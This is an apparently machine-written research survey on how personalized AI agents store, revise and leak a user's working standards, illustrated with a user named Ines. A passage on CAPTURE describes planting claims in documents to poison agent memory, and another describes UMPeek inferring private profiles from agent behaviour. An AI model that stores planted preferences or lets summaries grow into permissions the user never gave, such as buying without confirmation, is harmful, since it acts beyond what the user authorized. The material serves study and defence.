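The last factor favours lively music, because the user generally likes it. But someone who wanted lively music would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping, so the first factor on the right is tiny and the agent leaves the preference out. RP-Reasoner improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of known failures in a large commercial assistant. It would probably help less with Ines, because her requests are a line long whatever standard she has in mind, so their wording is poor evidence of whether she wants the figures checked.

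*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from more than a million anonymised social media interactions, covers more ways an agent can over-personalize. It may bring up an interest tiresomely often, reveal something sensitive, add personal details to a request that doesn't need them, or flatter the user. The researchers suggest that models are subject to an "over-personalization tax", meaning that the better they get at using what they know about someone, the more they overuse it. The results support this only in part, because adding a memory system made over-personalization worse for some models and better for others. A supplier would therefore have to test its own combination of model and memory system.

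### A bias towards applying

A model may wrongly apply a preference because it can't tell that the preference is out of place, or because it can tell and applies it anyway. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, distinguished between these explanations in four open models. They used RPEval and BenchPreS, a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues that tests whether models apply only the preferences that fit the norms of a communication. A liking for emojis, for instance, would be out of place in a letter to a bank. BenchPreS has 390 items with five preferences each, and about two-thirds of the preferences don't suit their item.

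The researchers first asked the models only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", then only to give an answer. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for leakage, meaning how strongly the answer reflected preferences the model should have ignored. Gemma-4-31B labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly, yet its answers scored 9.44 for leakage. The table also shows the results when the model did both tasks.

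| Task on BenchPreS | Gemma-4-31B, unsuitable preferences labelled correctly | Gemma-4-31B, leakage | Ministral-3-8B, unsuitable preferences labelled correctly | Ministral-3-8B, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 99% | – | 84% | – |
| Answer only | – | 9.44 | – | 9.33 |
| Label, then answer, in one reply | 90% | 1.83 | 19% | 8.62 |
| Label in one call, answer in another | – | 1.06 | – | 2.71 |

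Gemma's leakage fell sharply when it had to label the preferences before answering. Ministral's hardly fell, because its labels were worse when the task also required an answer afterwards. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, errors came more often from following a wrong label than from ignoring a correct one.

The researchers analysed the wrong labels with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Each label gets a score from the probabilities that the model gives the two words:

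s = ln p(Apply) − ln p(Suppress)

The model chooses "Apply" when s is above zero. Suppose Ines's rule about checking figures scores +2 for the pension paper and −2 for the travel note. The agent correctly applies it only to the paper. Now suppose the prompt adds that the agent must write the document afterwards, and both scores rise by 3. The rule still scores higher for the paper (+5) than for the note (+1), but the agent now applies it to both. The agent can still tell the cases apart as well as before, but it has become more willing to apply the rule.

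Jang and colleagues measured both quantities. The ability to tell cases apart is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. The bias is the average rise in the scores:

shift = ½ × (rise in the mean score of suitable preferences + rise in the mean score of unsuitable ones)

The experiment compared a prompt that asked only for labels with one that also asked for an answer. A third prompt asked the model to write "Task completed." after the labels, to check whether any second step would have the same effect. The scores were taken before the model had written any answer, so any difference had to come from the instruction alone.

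The request for an answer raised the scores in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 5.2. The third version changed them by −1.1 to +0.2. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the ability to tell cases apart changed no more than expected from noise. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the shift was 3.0, which multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 20. That would raise a preference's chance of getting that label from 10% to roughly 70%.

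If every score is too high by about the same amount, subtracting one constant should correct the labels. The researchers estimated this constant for each model and dataset from a fifth of the cases, then subtracted it from the scores for the rest. Ministral-3-8B then labelled 71% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences correctly, up from 15%. The models' answers improved less on the directly stated preferences in RPEval, where leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and stayed at 4.68 for Gemma.

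A supplier can use this correction only if it has access to the model's probabilities and a set of labelled cases. A simpler method is to ask about each preference in a separate call and give the model the resulting labels when it writes. On BenchPreS, the method reduced leakage from above 9 to between 1.1 and 3.3. But when the models had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations, as Ines's agent does, leakage fell by only 0.9 to 1.8 points.

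The study's models correctly labelled 74% to 81% of RPEval's irrelevant stated preferences, compared with 6% to 38% in the original test. It's unclear how much of this gap reflects better judgment, because the models were newer but also had an easier question, with two possible answers instead of three. Neither test covered standards for work. A judge that reads only the finished travel note can detect an unwanted emoji, but it can't tell whether the agent spent forty minutes on needless checking.

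### Carrying over only what follows

A stricter approach is to reuse an earlier decision only when it logically settles the new one. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* for agents that must decide whether to share a user's data. Suppose a user has let the agent give a bank her full social security number to open an account, and the same bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Her consent to share the whole number also covers part of it, so the agent can go ahead.

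The ARIEL system describes each request by the kind of data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the purpose. A language model uses the user's past decisions to arrange these details in hierarchies, for example from less to more sensitive data, then places the old and new requests in each hierarchy. Fixed rules check whether an earlier decision entails the same decision on the new request. If none does, the agent asks the user.

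On datasets about smart-home assistants and education, ARIEL reduced error by up to 40.6% in identifying requests the user would approve, compared with models that only had the past decisions in their prompt. Error was measured by the F1 score, which counts both wrong approvals and missed ones. ARIEL remained effective with as few as 20 past decisions.

The same reasoning works for some of Ines's standards. If she let the agent skip a test that saved three hours and left a 5% chance of a twenty-hour repair, she should also accept a 2% chance of the same repair for the same saving. If she complained that two hours was too slow for a travel note, three hours would be too slow as well. But her decision about the test doesn't show whether she would let the agent skip it if the repair would take forty hours or the release affected payments.

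A language model wrote the hierarchies, and any mistakes in them carry over to the conclusions. The model might rank staff announcements below board papers in importance and conclude that Ines will accept typos in one about redundancies. Sharing data is also a yes-or-no decision, and many of her standards aren't. Her comment on the lease paper doesn't strictly imply anything about the pension paper, so an agent that followed this method exactly would have to ask her again.

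### The price of a narrow scope

Several of these safeguards also made models ignore preferences that did apply.

| Safeguard | Preferences that don't apply | Preferences that do apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first about whether feedback applies (Stephan and colleagues) | Change in answers fell from 0.50 to 0.25 | Following the feedback fell from 0.68 to 0.40 |
| Filtering memories before the agent reads them (Dabas and colleagues) | 10% got through | 39% were lost |
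| Labelling before answering, Gemma-4-31B on BenchPreS (Jang and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83 | Score for meeting them fell from 8.23 to 6.81 |

The filter removed every irrelevant memory in the main tool-setting scenarios. It lost the 39% in 50 harder cases, where the connection to the task was indirect. In one, a user's interest in Peter Singer's ethics mattered for meal planning because it implied that the user was vegetarian. The separate labelling call did better. With it, Gemma scored 8.22 for meeting suitable preferences, almost the same as without any safeguard.

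When an agent ignores a standard that applies, Ines has to repeat her correction. Suppose she assigns six kinds of document and wants the figures checked in all of them. An agent that records each correction only for the kind of document she corrected will need six corrections, five more than necessary. After her first correction there is a 41% chance that the wide rule is true, so if the agent stores only the narrow rule, she will have to repeat the correction about twice on average (0.41 × 5), provided she notices every miss.

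The agent can limit how often Ines has to repeat herself by storing her correction with both possible scopes. It would follow the narrow rule for now and adopt the wide one if she made a second correction on any other kind of document. She would then have to repeat herself at most once, or 0.41 times on average. If the agent adopted the wide rule immediately, there would be a 59% chance that it was checking every note unnecessarily, and she might never find out why her notes were slow.

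Waiting for strong evidence has a drawback too, because it can take months. When Jiang and colleagues built their simulated users, they gave each possible preference one point for every explicit action that supported it, such as a like, and half a point for every implicit one, such as lingering on a post. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. Social media users generate thousands of signals a month. Ines assigns four board papers in six weeks, so even if she corrected every one, her agent would need thirty weeks to reach 20 points.

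The better starting scope also depends on which mistake Ines could correct. If the agent applies "check the figures" too narrowly, she will probably notice a wrong figure and correct it, so the agent can start by checking only board papers. Permissions should also start narrow, because an agent that extends "skip the test" from the export button to payments may cause harm before she can object. Prohibitions should start wider, so if Ines says "don't change how payments work without asking me", the agent should also ask before it changes bank details or payroll. If she didn't mean to include those, she loses a minute and can tell the agent to stop asking.

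## When the person or the record changes

Ines forwards the agent's internal notes unchanged for half a year, then starts sending them back. She may have raised her standards, perhaps because a new investor now gets copies. She may be stricter only this week, because the auditors are in the building. Or her standards may not have changed, and the agent has rewritten its record of them so often that "typos are fine" has become "errors are fine".

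All three cause drift, a growing gap between the stored requirement and Ines's present one, but they need different responses. If her standards have changed, the agent should replace the old requirement. If the cause is the audit, it should check carefully this week and keep the old requirement for later. If the record is wrong, it should go back to what she originally wrote. An agent that mistakes the audit week for a lasting change may keep checking notes carefully for months when she wants them within the hour.

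Lasting changes seem fairly common. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about preferences that included risk, planning and work style. Participants also named a planned new experience and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before the experience and about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, since each rating was one answer on one day. Participants had also picked preferences they expected to change.

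### A quality bar that moves

The normal model of Ines's quality bar assumed that the bar stays the same. To let it move, the agent can add some variance to its belief for every week that passes. After four board-paper readings averaging 80, its estimate was 73.8 and its variance 69. If the variance grows by 10 a week, it reaches 269 after 20 weeks without a correction. The estimate is still 73.8, because the passage of time doesn't show whether her bar has gone up or down. But the next correction counts for more:

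weight after 20 weeks = 269 / (269 + 400) = 0.40

weight straight after the fourth reading = 69 / (69 + 400) = 0.15

A new reading of 50 would therefore lower the estimate to 64.3 instead of 70.3. The agent's target for board papers, the 75th percentile of its belief, also rises from 79.5 to 84.9 while there are no new readings. It makes little sense that by week 16 the model is less certain about Ines than it was before her first correction, when the variance was 225. The model could avoid this by also moving the estimate slowly back towards the starting guess of 60.

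The growth rate determines how quickly the agent forgets. The table assumes one correction a week, for long enough that the weights have settled.

| Variance added each week | Weight of a new correction | Corrections needed to get within 5 points after a lasting 20-point change | Effect of one reading that is 20 points off | Typical error if her bar never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 28 | 1.0 points | 3 points |
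| 10 | 0.15 | 9 | 2.9 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 0.39 | 3 | 7.8 points | 10 points |

If an agent forgets quickly, it catches up with a real change in three weeks, but one unusual week moves its estimate by almost 8 points. After four ordinary corrections, only about one point of that error is left. An agent that forgets slowly barely reacts to the audit, but it needs more than half a year to catch up if Ines really has changed.

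The agent can do better than either if it knows about the audit. It could treat that week's corrections as noisier evidence of her usual bar, for example with a standard deviation of 40 instead of 20. Right after the fourth reading, this would cut the weight of a correction from 0.15 to 0.04. Ines would have to mention the audit, though, or the agent would have to find it in her calendar.

### Changes that nobody announces

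People often reveal a change without mentioning what it affects. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it. Some concern a single fact, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, one fact affects another, such as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed both remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it about other things, and tested each scenario in three ways:

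- **Direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False assumption:** since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- **Ordinary request:** can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over both kinds of scenario. The three memory systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
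|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Even Gemini usually accepted an assumption that it could have identified as outdated if asked directly. LightMem's problem began when it stored the new remark. Its search found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked for an update only 3.3% of the entries it found, so the store kept both the old and new entries.

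CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, reviews old entries whenever new evidence arrives, including entries on other subjects that the change might affect. It keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks it as unresolved, and later uses only the current ones. It did very well on the first two tests, but on ordinary requests, which are the closest to Ines's, it did worse than Gemini with the full history.

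*STALE* tests facts about people's lives, and an agent should treat standards differently in one respect. If Ines writes "since I don't mind typos, just send it", the agent should accept that as current evidence of her standard. Every scenario in the paper also contains a real change, so an agent loses no points for abandoning old memories too easily. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there, though the user might only be travelling. An agent that draws such conclusions could easily mistake a temporary change during an audit week for a new standard.

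*HorizonBench* similarly tests preferences, using simulated users who mention a life event without stating the new preference it led to. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. All 25 models Li and colleagues tested were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and their wrong answers matched the old preference more often than chance would predict. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

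Some of the questions may be unfair, because a person who becomes chief executive could still enjoy Socratic discussion. But two of the newest models were 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate when one added sentence stated the change. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Ines would therefore have fewer corrections to make if she wrote "the investor reads these now, so please check them".

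### Memory designs under changing preferences

In VitaBench 2.0, the benchmark of delivery, shopping and travel tasks, Chen and colleagues added, removed or changed some of each user's preferences between tasks without telling the agent. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three ways of using the history.

| Model | Full history in the input | Notes that the agent revises | Similarity search |
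|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.503 | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 0.421 | 0.410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.261 |

The five model configurations that did best with the full history all did worse with either kind of memory. Many weaker models did better with revised notes, perhaps because they struggled with long inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that every update and search loses some information, and that early errors carry over into later tasks.

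These averages combine changed and unchanged preferences, so they don't show how well each design handled the changes. Outdated preferences probably explain only part of the failures. Even when agents received each user's true preferences, the average rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 for Claude models and from 0.44 to 0.53 for DeepSeek models. MemPABench separated the changed preferences, and agents handled them poorly.

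Outdated entries also become a bigger problem as the store grows. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) deducted points when an answer relied on information that a simulated user had since changed or withdrawn. On a scale with a maximum of 300, six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 points for histories of a week and 29.5 for histories of three months. The researchers traced 16 of the 25 faulty recommendations they examined to an old preference that the system should have dropped.

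### When rewriting damages the record

An agent can also make a good record worse by revising it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that turn records of past tasks into general lessons and keep updating those lessons. The tasks included puzzles, simulated household chores and online shopping. The correct answers to the tasks didn't change, so any drop in performance had to come from the memory.

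In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without memory, then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but only 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. In ten repeats of the experiment, using 33 puzzles the model had solved at least once without memory, it never solved 13 of them after ten rounds of updates.

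The order and grouping of updates also mattered. On the household chores, updating in batches gave results 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass over the same records. Batches that mixed several kinds of chore lowered results more than batches of one kind, so Ines's agent should probably revise its notes on board papers and on releases separately.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do to its lessons on the puzzles.

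| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting and deletion gained 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. By these figures, seeing the earlier lessons did at least as much harm as rewriting, which the paper calls the most damaging single step. Early mistakes apparently influenced later lessons.

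More capable models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with it and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% with it and then fell to 48%, so memory still helped.

None of these tasks involved a person's standards, which are usually much simpler than methods for solving puzzles, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to what would happen to Ines's agent. The causes probably still apply. The models combined cases that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. An agent could do both by merging Ines's comments on a lease paper and a travel note into one rule about accuracy. It would also have more trouble noticing the damage, because a puzzle has a known answer, but when Ines rejects a note, the agent can't tell whether her standards have changed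 or its record of them has.

### From a mild preference to an absolute one

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of how repeated summaries can exaggerate a preference. A user says that he likes mildly spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

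The process is plausible, because a summary has to leave something out, and qualifiers like "mildly" or "in travel notes" are easy to cut. Each new summary is based on the previous one, so the agent can't recover a qualifier it has lost. If every rewrite had a 5% chance of dropping "in travel notes" from "typos are fine in travel notes", the phrase would have a 21% chance of surviving 30 rewrites.

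Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unaltered log and regularly correcting the notes against it. Without corrections, error can build up with every rewrite of the notes. If each rewrite adds at most a fixed amount of error and the corrections work, correcting the notes every N rewrites limits the total error to about N times that amount. Zhang and colleagues' single-pass result is some evidence that such corrections can work, since the model wrote good lessons when it was given all the original solutions.

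Exaggeration could do the most harm to an agent's record of how much risk someone accepts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a stored preference for fast checkout can gradually become permission to buy things without confirmation. Ines's agent could similarly turn "she approved the export fix quickly" into "she doesn't need to approve small fixes", although she never agreed to that.

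### A change of mind or a planted memory

Other people can change the record too. Ines's agent reads documents and web pages, and someone could plant a sentence in one of them to make the agent store a false preference. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tries to distinguish such planted claims from real changes of mind, temporary situations and remarks the user didn't mean seriously.

An agent that always accepts the newest statement is easy to manipulate. If it accepts only what the user writes, it will reject real changes that reach it through a summary or a shared document, and it can still be fooled when the user pastes in a planted passage. CAPTURE also considers how the stored preference has developed over time. A trained model then chooses whether to keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the new claim aside or ask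 the user. The agent can't use a claim that was set aside unless further evidence supports it.

| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims that affected a response |
|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Accept changes only from the user's messages | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Simpler model trained on the same examples | 82.1% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

The simpler model did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples. When attackers tailored their claims to CAPTURE, 24.7% of the claims succeeded, about the same as the 22.1% against the rule that accepts changes only from the user.

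For Ines, the results on temporary situations may matter more. When a preference depended on the situation, CAPTURE correctly limited the preference's scope 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that simply replaces contradicted entries. The test conversations were synthetic, but CAPTURE kept most of its advantage on histories from 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. The researchers had planted the claims themselves, and CAPTURE got answers to its questions from the participants' stored labels.

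### Keeping the record current

For each requirement, the agent should store when Ines first showed it and when she last confirmed it, so that it can work out how much its uncertainty has grown. It should also mark which entry is current, because dates alone won't make it follow the newer of two entries. *HabitusMem* labels each claim as active, superseded by a later one, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. If Ines goes back to accepting typos after the audit, an agent with these labels can restore the old requirement without learning it again.

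*HabitusMem* also keeps the original interactions and writes a fresh set of claims from them whenever the history or the request changes, so an error in one version doesn't carry over to the next. On VitaBench 2.0, it did better than the other memory systems its researchers compared, and better than giving the agent the full history. Once the originals become too long to read in full, the system uses only the beginning and the most recent part. Ines's corrections on 21 tasks would easily fit in full.

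Deciding when a requirement should expire is harder, because some should last longer than others. CAPTURE's confidence in a preference halves after about 69 days without confirmation if the preference is stable, 7 days if it belongs to a particular context, and a day and a half if it concerns a passing goal. Without this separation, the share of real changes that CAPTURE followed fell by 5.4 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues chose these rates by trial and error on synthetic users, so the rates are not evidence of how long a person's quality standards last.

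In Lam and colleagues' version, the clock restarts whenever the agent successfully retrieves an entry, so an outdated rule that the agent uses every day might never expire. CAPTURE is safer because it restarts the clock only when new evidence supports the entry. But after about 14 days without support, it deletes a claim it has set aside. Ines assigns a board paper only about every ten days, so a new standard for board papers would get one chance to be confirmed, or none if she was busy. Her agent would do better to count relevant tasks instead of days.

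None of these studies tested regular confirmation with real assigners, but some indirect evidence supports it. The share of real changes that CAPTURE followed rose by 3.6 percentage points when it could ask questions if unsure, and in *HorizonBench* one sentence about the change was enough to improve the answers. But the agent can't ask only when it is unsure, because it may be confident in an outdated note, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, so an entry's age alone should be able to trigger a question.

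When Ines next assigns that kind of task, the agent could ask, for example, "Do you still want forecasts left out of board papers?" It should avoid asking how much risk she accepts just after a release has failed, when her answer may be more cautious than usual. Permissions should expire sooner than prohibitions, because wrongly dropping a permission such as "you can skip the long test for export fixes" only means Ines has to answer one question. If the agent wrongly drops "ask me before changing payments", she may find out only when a payment goes wrong.

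## Privacy of a profile of someone's working standards

The better the agent's record of Ines, the more it reveals about how she works. After six months it might contain "accepts rushed work on Fridays" and "skips tests under pressure", neither of which she wrote. The first might come from a few Friday notes about the office rota, where a mistake hardly mattered, and the second from two releases she needed before payday. Both may be fair summaries of what happened, but someone who doesn't know the circumstances will read them as judgements of her character.

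Soft requirements are especially revealing because they show how much Ines will tolerate. An auditor or a supplier in a dispute with her could use her quality bar or risk appetite against her, but could hardly do the same with her preference for bar charts. Research on what agents infer about people in this way is just beginning, and includes benchmarks for latent privacy risks across sessions, such as *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026).

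### Messages to other people

An agent that writes to others for Ines may reveal her working standards to people who have no reason to know them. For example, it might tell the landlord's solicitor that "a quick check is fine, it's Friday", when that standard should only guide the agent's own work. Privacy researchers often judge such cases by contextual integrity. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains, this theory says that passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Those norms depend on the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing.

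*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect such norms when they have a memory of the user. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, on topics such as health, money and legal trouble, and gave each person about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate to share for each task, from the viewpoints of three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Eight models then each wrote five messages per task, with all of that person's facts in their input. The table shows five of the models.

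| Model | Facts revealed where inappropriate | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first column shows the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in the wrong setting, across all the tasks and all five attempts, not the number of messages that contained a leak. For GPT-5 this share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with one message each. Even a small chance of a leak in each message therefore matters for an agent that writes to outsiders every week.

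Models often picked the right subject but shared too much detail about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed and some it didn't. Other leaks had little to do with the task, such as telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. When told to include only what was strictly necessary, GPT-5 revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also left out more of the necessary ones. Letting a model reason before it wrote reduced leaks with almost no loss of necessary facts.

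Most of the facts in the benchmark were more sensitive than a preference for quick checks, so a model may be less careful with Ines's standards than with news of a divorce. The scoring counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so it missed hints. The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones aren't necessarily safer. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark to show that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at withholding irrelevant memories.

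Keeping the estimates in an ordinary program would also help here, because the model can't quote a quality bar that it has never read.

### People who can read the record

Ines's employer may be able to read the agent's memory store if it is on a company system, and so may the provider if it hosts the store. If a payment fails after a release and her manager searches the store for an explanation, the entry "Skips tests under pressure" would look like an admission, although the agent guessed it from two releases. The manager might also use the store to compare her with other staff, even though the agent has seen only the work she delegated.

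A colleague who shares the agent can learn about someone's profile without access to the files. Suppose the agent has learned that Ines checks releases less carefully on Fridays. If Tomas in engineering asks how to get a release approved quickly, the agent might advise him to send it to her on a Friday. Even if it never mentions her, he may notice that it checks his own work less on Fridays, because it is applying her standards to him. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) argues for checking whether an audience is authorized to see an entry before the entry reaches the model's context, so that the boundary between audiences doesn't depend on the model. This is stricter than giving the model everything and telling it to be discreet.

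### What an outsider can infer from behaviour

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can learn about a user without seeing the agent's record of that user. The outsider in their study is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. This person can send ordinary requests, read the replies and see the agent's visible actions, but cannot access the user's account or memory store and may not ask what the agent remembers.

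UMPeek infers facts about a user from the choices an agent makes when a request leaves them open. If the agent recommends only vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries a different task, such as arranging catering. It accepts a claim about the user only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

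The researchers ran nearly 49,000 tests with four benchmarks and three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests in each test. UMPeek had an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 would mean that it recovered everything and made no false claims. The best of seven existing methods scored 0.10. The agent's first reply alone revealed almost nothing (0.003). In a smaller comparison, follow-ups chosen based on earlier replies scored 0.65, while about the same number in a fixed order scored 0.28.

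UMPeek also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests, it scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. The researchers tested 20 preferences per service, after confirming that the service had stored each one, so these scores don't measure how much of a whole profile an outsider could recover. The personal assistant OpenClaw revealed the stored preference in its first reply in all 25 cases tested, which the researchers had selected in a similar way.

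These tests mostly covered personal tastes and facts. Working standards could be easier to infer, because a supplier can see how quickly Ines's agent replies and whether it questions an invoice. A supplier who noticed that the agent checks less on Fridays could send a doubtful invoice then. But the same behaviour might reflect the agent's defaults or a deadline rather than Ines's standards. In the smaller comparison, more than a third of UMPeek's claims were wrong, and Ines can't correct a false belief about her if she doesn't know someone holds it.

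Even the style of a message can reveal private information. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to infer facts such as health conditions and financial events from Claude Opus 4.6's routine messages. Its reported scores imply that it detected 64% of the facts that were in the model's memory, but also falsely detected 32% of those that weren't. A language model that checked only what the text revealed detected 8%, with 2% false alarms. The classifier's high false-alarm rate makes it poor evidence about any one person, but checking the text only for explicit disclosures misses much of what an observer could learn.

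Telling the agent to keep the profile confidential could make this kind of leak worse. In a separate test with secret numbers, the observer recovered 64% of digits when Claude had a long confidentiality policy and 5%, no better than guessing, when it had a single short line. The researchers suggest that a model avoids the value it is protecting, which reveals the value. Nobody has shown that this happens with something as vague as someone's standard for quality.

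### Defences and their effect on the work

Li and colleagues tested three defences against UMPeek. PrivacyChecker checks before each reply whether sharing the information would be appropriate. A "theory of mind" defence assesses what the other person could do with the reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without the profile. It adds up the differences over several requests and withholds choices once the total reveals too much.

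The first column of figures gives UMPeek's average F1 score, so lower is better. The others give the agent's task score on each benchmark, where higher is better.

| Defence | User information recovered | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

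After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much with PrivacyChecker as with no defence, and about 90% as much with the theory-of-mind defence. Both defences check one reply at a time, so they can miss what several individually harmless replies reveal together. The counterfactual defence protected the user best on average, but it had the lowest task score on two benchmarks. None of its settings both stopped recovery and kept the agent's normal performance.

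Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because a profile is useful only if it changes what the agent does, and the observer studies those changes. But Ines doesn't need the agent to use her standards everywhere. The agent could check every supplier's invoice the same way and use what it has learned only for work that comes back to her. It would then sometimes check an invoice more carefully than she wants, but suppliers would learn much less about her.

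### Asking before a risky message

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested how people feel about an agent that shares their information. The 450 participants, all in the United States, provided real personal details, including some that they didn't want the others in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. Each participant had one of nine versions of the agent, which combined three levels of access with three levels of autonomy:

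- **Access:** all the participant's details, only those not marked as sensitive, or none.
- **Autonomy:** the agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when it detected sensitive information, or never asked.

People worried most and trusted the agent least when it had all their details. Full access increased worry and reduced trust less when the agent asked for approval only of risky messages. People with this kind of agent reported less concern and more trust than people who approved every message, apparently because they felt more in control. People whose agent never asked were about as concerned as those who approved every message.

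Approving every message didn't make people especially good at spotting leaks either. The share who correctly identified them was 68% among people asked to approve risky messages, 62% among those asked to approve every message and 58% among those who weren't asked to approve any. With about 150 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Of the people whose agent had full access, 37% failed to recognise that it had shared something they had marked as sensitive.

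Participants could be less concerned without being better protected. The agent that asked about risky messages could still read everything, and its detector missed about 16% of the messages that contained sensitive information. It would probably miss a larger share of the messages that reveal Ines's standards, because "no need to double-check this" looks harmless. The study also lasted 15 minutes at most and didn't show participants a profile the agent had inferred. People might react quite differently to reading that they skip tests under pressure.

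### Rights over an inferred profile

In the European Union, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers a record like Ines's. Its opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability and behaviour. An estimate of how much risk Ines accepts in a release closely fits this definition. The regulation gives her four relevant rights, and she should normally get a response to a request within a month.

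| Right | What Ines can ask for | Difficulty with an inferred standard |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her data, the purpose of holding it and who receives it | If the standard is in the model's weights, there may be no sentence to show her |
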